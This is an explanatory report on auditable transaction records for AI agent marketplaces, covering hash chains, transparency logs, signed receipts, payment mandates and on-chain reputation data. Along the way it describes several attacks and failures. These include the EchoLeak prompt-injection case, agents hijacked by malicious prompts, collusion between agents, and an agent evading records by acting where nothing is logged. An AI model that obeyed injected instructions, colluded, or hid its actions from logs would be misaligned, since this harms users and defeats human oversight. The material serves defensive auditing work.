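# Transparency and auditable transaction records in AI agent marketplaces

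## Why would agent marketplaces need auditable transaction records?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with little human direction, for example by searching the web, running code or making payments. Agents can now deal with one another as well as with people. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to outside tools and data. In an agent marketplace, agents find, hire and pay other agents. A transaction record for each deal shows who acted, on whose authority, what the buyer asked for, what the seller delivered and what it cost.

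Each agent has an owner, the person or firm it acts for, and an operator, the party that runs it (many researchers call the operator the deployer). The owner and operator can be the same, but one company may also operate agents for thousands of owners. This matters for records because the operator usually holds the data, while someone harmed by an agent will want to find its owner.

### The patchwork hypothesis

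In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper revised in May 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a network of less capable agents, each passing tasks to whichever other agent has the right skill or tool. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Most safety methods assume instead that AGI will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test and correct before release. But agents that pass every individual test may still collude or fail to coordinate, and a network could reach general capability without anyone releasing a general system, or even noticing. The researchers therefore want to govern the dealings between agents as well as the agents themselves. They see an advantage in this, because a model's internal reasoning is opaque, whereas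 a market's designers can observe trades and set rules for them. To have that advantage, someone must keep a record of the trades.

Part of Tomašev and colleagues' argument is out of date. They point to the patchy skills of models at the time, most of which could handle software tasks of less than three hours, but by late 2026 the strongest models often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their argument from price holds up better, since a buyer with a routine task has little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheap specialist will do. Marketplaces would need records even without AGI, because ordinary agents can also produce a loss that nobody can explain.

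### A report with a wrong figure

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis divided among several agents. Agent A takes the job and has agent B search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs code on the figures to find trends, and A writes the summary. Suppose A hired B, C and D on a marketplace from three different owners, and sells the report with a wrong revenue figure for one company. The buyer invests based on the report and loses money.

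The buyer saw its own order, the price and the finished report, and may not have known that B, C and D existed. A saw what the other three delivered, but not how they produced it. B saw its search results and the filings it passed on. C saw those filings and the figures it returned, but could not tell whether the company had since issued a correction. D saw C's figures and B's market news, but not the filings.

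The error could have entered at any of four points. B may have fetched a filing that the company had already replaced, C may have read thousands as millions, D's code may have overwritten the number, or A may have miscopied it. Any of these mistakes can leave the same wrong number in the report. The buyer can complain only to A, and A's owner can blame the three suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them accountable.

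A few months earlier, the same research group had described this blind spot in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a user receives an answer from one agent without seeing that three others did part of the work. The paper notes that no single party may have access to the state of the whole system. The passage is about credit, and it proposes that payment and reputation should flow back along the chain to every agent that made a useful contribution. An investigator could follow the same chain back to look for an error, but a list of who earned a share of the fee would only narrow the search to four agents, without showing which one made the error.

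That earlier paper also based its oversight plan on records. Automated overseers would watch the market, automated adjudicators could freeze a suspicious account or transaction, and human experts would take the hardest cases. All would rely on ledgers that nobody can alter and on audit trails in a standard format. Tomašev and colleagues expected such records to make the question of legal liability tractable, but not to settle it, since liability may fall on different parties depending on whether the cause was, say, a faulty model, bad input data, a malicious user or an attack by another agent.

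### The transparency passage

Under the heading "Transparency", *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) calls for agents' actions and decisions to have auditable provenance, meaning a recorded chain of the inputs, decisions and actions that led to a result. The record should include the "key decision parameters", which the paper does not list. For C, these might include the document and table it used, the units it assumed, and any rule it followed for choosing between conflicting numbers.

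The provenance should be structured so that overseers can trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to its "root decision". If agent B delivered an outdated filing and agent C copied it faithfully, the root would seem to be B's choice of document. But if agent A had given B so small a budget that B stopped at the first search result, an overseer could trace the harm further back to A's instruction, and perhaps to the price that A's owner had set. A good record lets an investigator see all of these steps, but it doesn't determine which one is the root.

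Tomašev and colleagues say there should also be mechanisms to protect the records from tampering. They suggest an append-only ledger, where parties can add entries but can't change existing ones unnoticed, because each entry carries a fingerprint of its data and a link to the previous entry. They present the ledger as one way to meet the requirement ("could be achieved"), so another mechanism might do. The ledger would hold logs of decisions as well as transactions. A payment history alone would fall short because it would show that A paid C, but not what C did with the filing.

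Tomašev and colleagues call for reporting standards that track the capabilities, limitations and risks of all agents, models and tools. They also propose market-wide hubs for reports of vulnerabilities and incidents. Only vetted human overseers and designated monitoring systems would have access, because attackers could otherwise use the reports to find weaknesses. They don't specify here who would write the entries, how long the entries must be kept or who would pay to store them.

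### What else depends on the records

The framework has four layers: market design, baseline safety of each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. The ledger is part of market design, and much of the other three layers relies on it.

To detect collusion, overseers would search the network of transactions for circular trades, or for price-fixing among agents that are supposed to be independent. Pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high without communicating, by observing the market. A log of prices might reveal this even though a log of messages would not.

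To monitor the system as a whole, overseers need a continuous view of transactions, dependencies and information flows, so that they can spot, for example, an agent that too many others rely on. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when the number of transactions between agents suddenly jumps. Stopping a job also requires records, because whoever interrupts agent A has to know which tasks it has already handed to agents B, C and D.

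After an incident, investigators would need forensic tools that turn a mass of raw traces into a readable graph of how the failure spread. Tomašev and colleagues ask for standardised logs to support these tools. The logs would record prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment as well as outputs. This proposal goes further than the transparency passage and is closer to a usable specification.

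They are most cautious about liability. They write that linking an outcome to the actions that led to it is difficult with one agent and likely to be harder with many. They look to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity in place of its employees. If that model were applied to the report, the buyer might not have to prove whether B or C made the mistake. The four owners would still need the record to divide the loss among themselves.

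All of these uses assume that the names in the record can be traced to an owner. The framework would therefore bar an agent from trading until it has registered a cryptographic identifier and the market has bound that identifier to the owner's verified legal identity. The rule also covers agents that other agents create.

Tomašev and colleagues' framework concerns a future large-scale network of agents, not an existing market, and they write that many of their measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". Other researchers have begun to develop parts of it. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a "governance graph", a public data structure, separate from the agents, that would track each agent's status, violations and sanctions. Regulators could inspect its rules without seeing anyone's proprietary code. The graph might show them that C had broken rules before, but they would still need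 the contents of the job to explain the revenue figure.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

The DeepMind proposal builds on earlier governance research. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and distinguishes three ways to obtain it.

An agent identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It can include an "agent card" with details of the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and firms behind it. With identifiers, A would know which agent it had hired to read the filings.

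Real-time monitoring lets the operator check an agent's behaviour as it happens and block it. This requires no stored log, just as a chat service can filter out a message without keeping a copy. It works best against breaches of clear rules, such as a forbidden action or a leak of sensitive data. Monitoring would probably miss a plausible but wrong revenue figure, because it breaks no such rule.

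Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. The main reason to keep them, which Chan gives in a blog summary of *Visibility into AI Agents*, is that people may recognise behaviour as harmful only long after it occurred. Chan and colleagues describe logs ranging from high-level summaries or samples, through records of significant actions only, to accounts of everything the agent does, which a regulator might demand in high-risk settings. A summary might state that C extracted forty figures from three filings, while a full log would show each figure and the page it came from. The full log would also cost more to keep, take more expertise to analyse and expose more private information.

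However detailed it is, each log covers only part of the chain. An operator can see all of its own agent's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them, and a tool provider sees only the calls to its tool. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which the DeepMind researchers cite for auditable provenance, gives the example of agent A passing an infectious prompt to agent B, after which A's operator would not observe what happens to B. Existing access tokens do not help much, because each works for one service and cannot connect an agent's activity across several counterparties. The paper proposes agent IDs that would link sub-agents to the agent that created them, and "identity binding", which authenticates a person or company and ties the agent to it. The identity need not be public, and the paper compares it to a car's licence plate, which a registry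 can connect to a driver.

### What a useful record contains

A security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows how little outputs and public accounts reveal about causes. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after they reported it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) could determine from public information what had happened but not why. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. To find out which, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

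Ezell and colleagues use cases like this to derive a list of what operators and developers should keep. The right-hand column below applies that list to the financial report.

| Part of the record | What it could settle about the revenue figure |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions: the standing system prompt and the specific request | Whether A asked C for annual or quarterly revenue |
| External information the agent received | Whether B passed on an outdated filing |
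| Reasoning traces | Whether C noticed two conflicting numbers and chose one |
| Responses and actions, including calls to tools | Whether D's code changed the number |
| Timestamps and identifiers for session, model and component | Whether the company's correction appeared before or after B's search |
| System version, settings and change logs | Whether an update to C introduced the fault, and whether a rerun repeats it |
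| Tool versions, errors and access limits | Whether a paywall kept B from the newest filing |

Reasoning traces can expose a false assumption that does not appear in the output, but Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

The list covers one agent at a time. To follow a figure across four operators, an investigator would also need a job reference shared by all four logs, the terms and payment for each hire, and the owner of each agent. Without a registry, even identifying the owner is a research problem. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) addresses the case where someone observes an agent's behaviour but does not know whose agent it is. The method uses "canaries", distinctive content that reaches the agent and that the vendor can later search for on its own side, so agents do not all have to be registered in advance.

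Records may also be deleted before anyone knows they are needed. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. The buyer of the report might not discover the wrong figure until the company publishes its next quarterly results, by which time a 30-day log would be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as with agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases.

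Longer chains make the gaps worse. If C had hired another agent to read scanned pages, A might have had no way to monitor it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that in such cases the agent in the middle should vouch for the work below it with a summary report. Its example is a completed sub-task with a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of processor time. Such a score doesn't show which page each number came from, and it is C's own account of work for which C may be to blame.

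## How can a record be protected against alteration and omission?

A transaction record can fail in three ways, and each needs its own defence. C's operator might log a false revenue figure from the start, change a logged figure after the buyer complains, or never log the job. Engineers understand alteration best, and the ledger that the DeepMind researchers suggest mainly protects against it.

The fingerprints in that ledger are hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

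### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the recorder computes each hash from the new entry together with the hash before it:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. Suppose the ledger for the financial report holds three entries:

- Entry 1: B delivers the company's annual filing. h(1) = H(entry 1, h(0))
- Entry 2: C returns revenue of $840 million. h(2) = H(entry 2, h(1))
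- Entry 3: D returns a growth rate based on C's figure. h(3) = H(entry 3, h(2))

After the complaint, someone changes entry 2 to the true revenue, $480 million, to make C look innocent. Anyone who recomputes h(2) gets a different value from the stored one. The forger can overwrite h(2) as well, but then the stored h(3) no longer matches, because it was computed from the old h(2). Deleting, inserting or swapping entries breaks the links in the same way.

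*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports a test of chained logs using an open-source Python library of the same name. Verification caught all 2,000 random edits, swaps, deletions and insertions, as the mathematics implies it should. Recording took 22 microseconds per entry, a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to answer.

But a chain alone doesn't stop tampering by someone who controls the whole file. That person can change entry 2, recompute h(2) and h(3), and hand over a ledger that passes every check. AuditWeave needs about four seconds to record 100,000 entries, so rewriting a log of that size would take about as long. The newest entry is the easiest to alter, since no later hash depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. Its hash chain exposed the change at nine positions and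 missed it at the last entry.

The solution is to give the latest hash to an outsider. If A sends h(3) to the buyer along with the report, a forger would have to produce an altered chain that still ends in h(3), which is infeasible. That one hash protects every entry before it. Later entries remain exposed until A sends a newer hash, so a careful recorder sends hashes often.

### Proving one entry out of a million

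With a simple chain, checking C's entry against a lodged hash requires all the entries that came after it, and many of those may concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. Say a fourth entry records that A delivered the report. The recorder hashes each entry separately to get m1, m2, m3 and m4, then hashes them in pairs:

m12 = H(m1, m2)

m34 = H(m3, m4)

root = H(m12, m34)

The recorder lodges only the root. To prove that C's entry is in the tree, it gives the investigator the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes m1 and m34. The investigator hashes the entry to get m2, combines it with m1, combines the result with m34, and compares the outcome with the lodged root. The investigator never sees the other entries. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries (about 2 to the power of 20) needs 20 hashes,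 or 640 bytes.

A transparency log is an append-only Merkle tree that outsiders can check with short proofs. Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, exposes wrongly issued website certificates. Besides inclusion proofs, such a log can supply consistency proofs, which show that today's tree extends yesterday's without changing earlier entries.

A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees, showing the buyer one with C's original figure and C's owner one with the altered figure. Each tree would pass every check on its own. Independent witnesses make this harder. They sign each new root only after checking that it extends the last one they saw, and readers reject any root without enough signatures, so the operator would have to persuade witnesses to sign both versions. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol under which a diverse group must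 validate and log a statement before anyone accepts it.

### Who signs the entry?

Hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses preserve whatever someone wrote, even if it was false. If C's operator logs $480 million while C sends A $840 million, the ledger will protect the false entry as well as it would a true one. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals whole agent runs with signatures, timestamps and a Merkle log, and acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record that no later check would detect.

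A digital signature shows which key approved an entry, so it matters who holds that key. In Figuera's survey of several projects that issue signed receipts for agent actions, most projects leave the key with the operator.

| Who signs | Examples | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent or its platform | Agent Receipts, Agent Passport System | The party under examination writes its own record |
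| A gateway between the agent and outside services | AgentROA, Attested Intelligence, Pipelock | The operator usually runs the gateway, and traffic can bypass it |
| The service that receives the call | Sello, partly Signet | The service must agree to take part, and may lie |

Having an agent sign its own log is the weakest arrangement, because an attacker who hijacks the agent through a malicious prompt may also control what it writes. A gateway runs as a separate process and can keep its signing key away from the agent, which helps against a hijacked agent but not against a dishonest operator. A service that the agent calls sees the request directly and holds a signing key that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

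Figuera argues for this last arrangement and compares the service to a notary. The comparison table in *Notarized Agents* lists no rival system as having it. That seems harsh on Signet, because Figuera also says that a tool server using Signet signs its responses with its own key.

The notary comparison also fits a marketplace less well than it fits ordinary web services. When A hires C, C signs the receipt. C can attest to A's request, but it may also be the source of the wrong figure. Its signature is still useful because C can't later disown what it signed. But if C signed a false account of its answer, A's copy would conflict with C's receipt, and A's owner couldn't tell from them which was right. If A and C had both signed the same answer, their signatures would settle what C told A.

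### How Sello works

Figuera's protocol, Sello, gives an agent's owner a record that neither the agent nor its operator can forge. For A's purchase from C, it works as follows.

1. A's owner creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public key goes into the authorisation token that A must show when it calls a service. The token's issuer signs it, so A cannot swap in a different key.
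2. A calls C and presents the token. C checks the issuer's signature and then does the work or refuses it.
3. C writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the result (success, error or denied), the time, and hashes of the request and the answer.
4. C encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, so that only the owner can read it. C then signs the encrypted receipt with its own key. An unencrypted header identifies C's key, the log, and the token, which appears as a hash.
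5. C submits the signed receipt to a public transparency log with independent witnesses, and the log returns an inclusion proof.
6. To retrieve the receipts, A's owner hashes the token and searches the log for that value. For each result the owner checks the inclusion proof, looks up C's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

The receipt contains hashes of the request and the answer, not their text. If A's owner kept C's answer, its hash should match the one in the receipt, and C could not later claim to have sent a different number. Without a copy, the owner learns only that C gave some answer at a certain time. The receipt also doesn't show how C arrived at the number. If C called a tool, the receipt for that call would go to C's owner, under a different token. An investigator would need several owners to cooperate to trace the whole job.

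Figuera also deals with stolen keys. A thief with C's key could issue false receipts and backdate them to before the theft. Sello therefore uses the time the log added a receipt instead of the time the service wrote in it. The owner rejects any receipt logged after the key was revoked, but forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass. If the owner loses the private encryption key, every past receipt becomes unreadable.

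The cryptography requires little processing time or storage. On a laptop, each receipt took up 467 bytes and about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time to create. Checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds, so an owner could verify 100,000 in roughly half a minute. But Figuera ran these tests with a mock log inside the same program, so the figures exclude the overhead of the network and of running a real log. A service could submit receipts in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait, but a crash before they reach the log might lose some.

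Getting services to take part is a bigger problem than speed. In May 2026, Figuera wrote that Sello had zero adoption and that services had no reason to issue receipts. A regulator could require receipts, or customers might pay more to services that provide them. Figuera also suggests tying receipts to settlement, so that a service gets its money only once it has issued one. This seems to suit an agent marketplace best, because the marketplace already handles payment.

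### Missing entries

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log, but it cannot show completeness, meaning that no relevant entry is missing from the results. Suppose A called C twenty times and the log returns ten receipts. All ten can have valid signatures and inclusion proofs even though half the record is missing.

The log's operator may be hiding the other ten, but there are innocent explanations too. Sello uses Rekor, a public log built for software signatures, as its reference log. Rekor doesn't index every field in a receipt's header, so a search by token may need extra infrastructure. The owner may also have searched one log when C had submitted the receipts to another. Figuera proposes three remedies, none of which the first version of Sello provides:

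- **Signed search results.** The log's operator signs a statement that the results include every matching entry up to a given size of the log. A false statement would be evidence against the operator, but someone would first have to discover that it was false.
- **A full audit.** The owner downloads the whole log and searches it independently. The operator can then no longer hide entries by leaving them out of search results, but the download becomes expensive as the log grows.
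- **Several logs.** The service submits each receipt to several independent logs and the owner searches them all. Hiding a receipt would take collusion among all the logs that hold it. Each extra log adds cost, and the service has to submit to all of them reliably.

All three remedies work only for receipts that reached a log. If C never issues a receipt, or A does part of the job through a service outside the system, even a full audit will find nothing. Figuera calls the agent's version of this omission the suppression attack: an empty log could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it acted where nobody was recording.

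Selected services could issue "heartbeat" receipts at regular intervals, whether or not the agent called them, so that a gap would suggest interference. But the operator might block these receipts, and Figuera has not built this part. Another option is to compare the agent's own log with the receipts. If the log shows a call without a matching receipt, Figuera concludes that either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. That conclusion is too strong while few services issue receipts, since the service may not support them. In a marketplace, a payment without a receipt would be a better warning sign, because the payment leaves its own record.

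Gateways can also leave gaps in a record. Agent Flight Recorder cannot record actions that bypass its gateway, so Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from its goals. For future work, they suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. This would make the gateway harder to bypass.

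Entries can also be missing even when everyone is honest. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made over the Model Context Protocol. But it captured an average of only 65% of all the evidence that the ten test scenarios were supposed to produce, because it did not yet capture some categories of event at all.

Even a log that covers everything can lose entries when several programs write to it at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this on an append-only log of agents' actions. The log lost 9.66% of entries with two programs writing at once, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight, and some of the surviving lines were garbled. When the same system wrote one entry at a time, the log was complete.

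A file lock, which makes each writer wait its turn, prevented any loss of entries in all of Jing's repeated tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Agent Flight Recorder sends all entries through a single writer for a similar reason. A busy marketplace would have far more than eight agents writing at once, so its designers should test for lost entries under realistic load. Hashing won't reveal entries lost before they join the chain, because a chain built from the surviving entries passes verification.

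### Anchoring the record on a blockchain

Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain as an external store for hashes. It links events in a hash chain, groups them into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and links the tree's root to the previous one. The blockchain receives only this 32-byte linked root and a pointer to the one before. In the researchers' tests, recording took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

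Larger batches are cheaper, but leave recent entries unprotected for longer. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation their contract used in 100 transactions on a test network and projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events. The table shows their estimates, which assume one event per second, for Ethereum and for a layer-2 network, a cheaper system built on top of Ethereum.

| Events per batch | Time covered by a batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
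| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Fees fluctuate, but on these figures the layer-2 network is cheap enough that cost is hardly an objection. In the experiments, anchoring the log to the blockchain exposed all ten attempts to present a second version of its history, while the same system without anchoring exposed none. Witnesses could also catch this kind of fork, but the researchers did not test their design against a witnessed log, so it is unclear how much the blockchain adds to a good transparency log.

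Bindschaedler and colleagues make a better argument for a public blockchain in disputes between strangers. A transparency log or timestamping authority works if both sides have agreed to trust it. Without such an agreement, A's owner and C's owner can both read a public blockchain that neither controls. The researchers accept that a log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have agreed on one. A marketplace could make that agreement a condition of entry.

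Even with a blockchain, the parties must know which contract and which account hold the genuine roots. They also need someone to store the entries and proofs. If C's operator loses the only copy of the log, the root on the blockchain shows that a log existed, but the revenue figure cannot be recovered.

### Signed payment authorisations

Records of payment authority are more developed than records of work. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets agents pay while their owners are away. It also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, a FIDO working group will develop it further alongside a contribution from Mastercard.

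AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* expresses permission as signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, which sets limits the agent must respect, or closed, which ties it to one purchase.

Suppose A's owner wants A to buy data extraction without asking each time. The owner approves open mandates that allow one job, for at most $5, from C or two other sellers. The owner must approve them on a screen run by ordinary software, not a language model. The mandates include A's public key, so no other agent can use them. When A chooses C, C signs an offer that states the job and a price, say $3. A then signs closed mandates that contain the offer's hash. C checks the purchase against the owner's limits, and the payment provider checks the payment. C and the payment processor each return a signed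 receipt. In a dispute, the shared hash connects the purchase to the payment.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. If a malicious prompt makes A choose the worst of the three sellers, the mandates still limit the loss to $5, but they don't prevent the bad purchase.

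AP2's documents do not show that C did the work properly. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a receipt for a completed checkout gives its status, issuer and time, a hash of the mandate and an order number. The receipt has no field for delivery or quality, so C could send the wrong revenue figure and still hold a complete and valid set of AP2 documents. A marketplace could partly fix this by putting detailed terms into the offer, whose format AP2 leaves open. The record would then at least show whether A had ordered annual or quarterly revenue.

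The specification also does not cover how long anyone must keep these documents, how an investigator would retrieve them, or how one shopping agent could pass its mandate to another. If C hired another agent to read scanned pages, C's owner could authorise that purchase separately, but AP2 has no standard way to link it to the job A ordered.

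## What can investigators learn from the records that exist?

Public blockchains are the easiest place to start, because anyone can read the payments that agents make on them. Many of these payments use x402, a protocol named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". Suppose A buys C's data extraction through x402. A requests the service, and C's server replies with the code 402, a price of $3 and an address to pay. A signs an authorisation for $3 in USDC, a digital coin pegged to the dollar. A third party called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and the coins move from A's wallet to C's.

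The blockchain now holds a permanent record of the two wallet addresses, the amount and the time. It doesn't show what A asked for or whether C delivered it.

### A census of agent payments

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a low-cost blockchain built on Ethereum, from September 2025 to June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. The researchers then tried to work out how much of this was real trade.

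The usual signs of fake trading, such as automated, regular or identical payments, are little help here because an honest agent that buys data at a fixed price may pay the same small sum thousands of times, day and night. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They grouped wallets that were first funded by the same source, often in identical amounts, or whose addresses shared an unlikely pattern of characters. They did not link wallets through exchanges or other shared hubs, because that would have grouped strangers together.

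| Category | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or money circulated in a group and none left it | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belonged to one linked group, but some money left the group | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient was outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

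Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then all stopped within two seconds of one another. Self-payment is the simplest form of the circular trading that the DeepMind researchers want overseers to look for.

The internal payments are harder to judge. In the largest group, around a service called lnpay, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's central wallet, which sent 98% of what it received back to the funder. Such a group could be a platform's internal bookkeeping for real customers, so Ling and colleagues don't call the payments fake, but they say nobody should count them as trade between independent parties.

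Excluding the fictitious payments, at most $20.3 million of the total could be independent trade. Only about $188,000 of the unattributed money reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. The true figure could lie anywhere between these amounts, because the rest of the unattributed money went to addresses that might belong to private services or to ordinary wallets, and some internal payments might reflect real purchases. It could even be below $188,000, since a buyer and seller with no known link may still be related.

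Payment counts are also cheap to inflate. Facilitators pay the network fees, and Ling and colleagues estimate that about $356,000 in fees would reproduce all 136.7 million payments. Services have a reason to inflate their counts because public rankings count completed transactions. This makes newer totals hard to interpret. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, using data they collected in August 2026. The payments were worth $639,049 and went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. Counts of wallets and payments cannot establish Jin and colleagues' interpretation that this is a market of small, repeated purchases.

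### Wallets, owners and reputations

Nobody can alter these blockchain records unnoticed, but the records don't show who controls a wallet. A signature identifies a key rather than a person, and one person can create any number of wallets. Shared funding suggests that wallets have the same owner, but a platform that runs agents for thousands of customers may fund all their wallets from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore don't claim that each group of wallets has a single controller. If C's wallet had received thousands of payments, A couldn't tell from the blockchain whether they came from many customers or from C's owner using many wallets.

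ERC-8004, a standard launched on Ethereum in January 2026, is meant to give agents a public identity and reputation. One registry lists agents and another collects ratings of them. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
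| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are little more than placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description of the agent. Xiong and colleagues call the services "live" in their summary, but they counted services declared in agents' files, so some may not respond. Each entry also belongs to a wallet, so an investigator still has to find out who holds the key.

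The rating registry bars an agent's registered owner and operator from rating it, but either can get around this by funding a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first funder. This method can wrongly flag strangers who got their first coins from the same platform, and it can miss a manipulator who funds each wallet from a different source. In the largest groups, however, reviewers also rated many agents with the same scores and labels, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

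A good reputation costs very little to fake. Suppose C has n ratings that average m out of 100, and its owner wants to raise the average to t. The number of perfect scores the owner must add is

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more perfect scores of 100 to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one. On Base, the median cost of a rating was $0.0027. The registry doesn't cap scores at 100, so a single extreme score can move an agent's average to any level, however many honest ratings it has.

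Ratings could be more useful if reviewers had to prove they had bought something. The standard has an optional field for proof of payment, but on each blockchain at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task.

### Approval without proof of good work

Investigators may learn little about the work from a customer's approval, even an honest one. In *SoK*, a review of the infrastructure for decentralised agent markets, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems and standards, including AP2, x402 and ERC-8004. They tested, among other things, whether the records would let someone reconstruct a disputed decision from its inputs, the procedure and the evidence behind the outcome. None fully supported this. Eight gave partial support or needed extra assumptions, and four gave none. The comparison excludes closed platforms, whose internal records may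 be better or worse.

Sun and colleagues also examined feedback on the first 10,000 agents in Ethereum's registry. They found 980 feedback records and could retrieve and read the supporting documents for 219. None of these documents had a task or job number in the fields they searched. Two pointed to payments that the researchers could confirm on Base, although one named the wrong blockchain. Neither contained a hash of the delivered work, so the researchers could connect a reviewer to a payment but not the payment to a particular piece of work.

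Payment after approval isn't strong evidence either. An escrow holds a buyer's money until an evaluator approves the work. Sun and colleagues ran ERC-8183, a draft escrow standard, on a local test blockchain. Each task was to provide the hash of a document, so a program could check every answer.

| Who or what decides | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evaluator approves or rejects | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
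| A program checks the answer, but only the evaluator can start it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program checks the answer, and the seller can start it | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

In the first version, the escrow checks only that the approval comes from the evaluator's address. The program stops bad payments, but if the evaluator doesn't respond, good work can still go unpaid until the seller gains the right to start the check. The researchers designed these cases to expose weaknesses, so the results show what the escrow allows but don't measure how often it goes wrong in use.

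A revenue figure is harder to check than a hash. As with AP2's documents, the escrow's record could look the same whether C had sent the right figure or the wrong one, so an investigator would need the filing to determine which it was.

Language models used as evaluators also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues had models judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. One model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 answers below the pass mark and failed to approve 19 of the 48 that met it. The researchers passed all the models' decisions through the escrow, which carried out every one, including the wrong ones.

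### Finding the step that went wrong

Investigators can learn more from logs of the agents' work than from payment records. Researchers test automatic methods for finding the cause of a failure on logs of failed jobs in which human annotators have marked the agent and step at fault. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 such logs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early methods, which had a language model read the log and identify the source of the failure, often scored below 10% on long logs.

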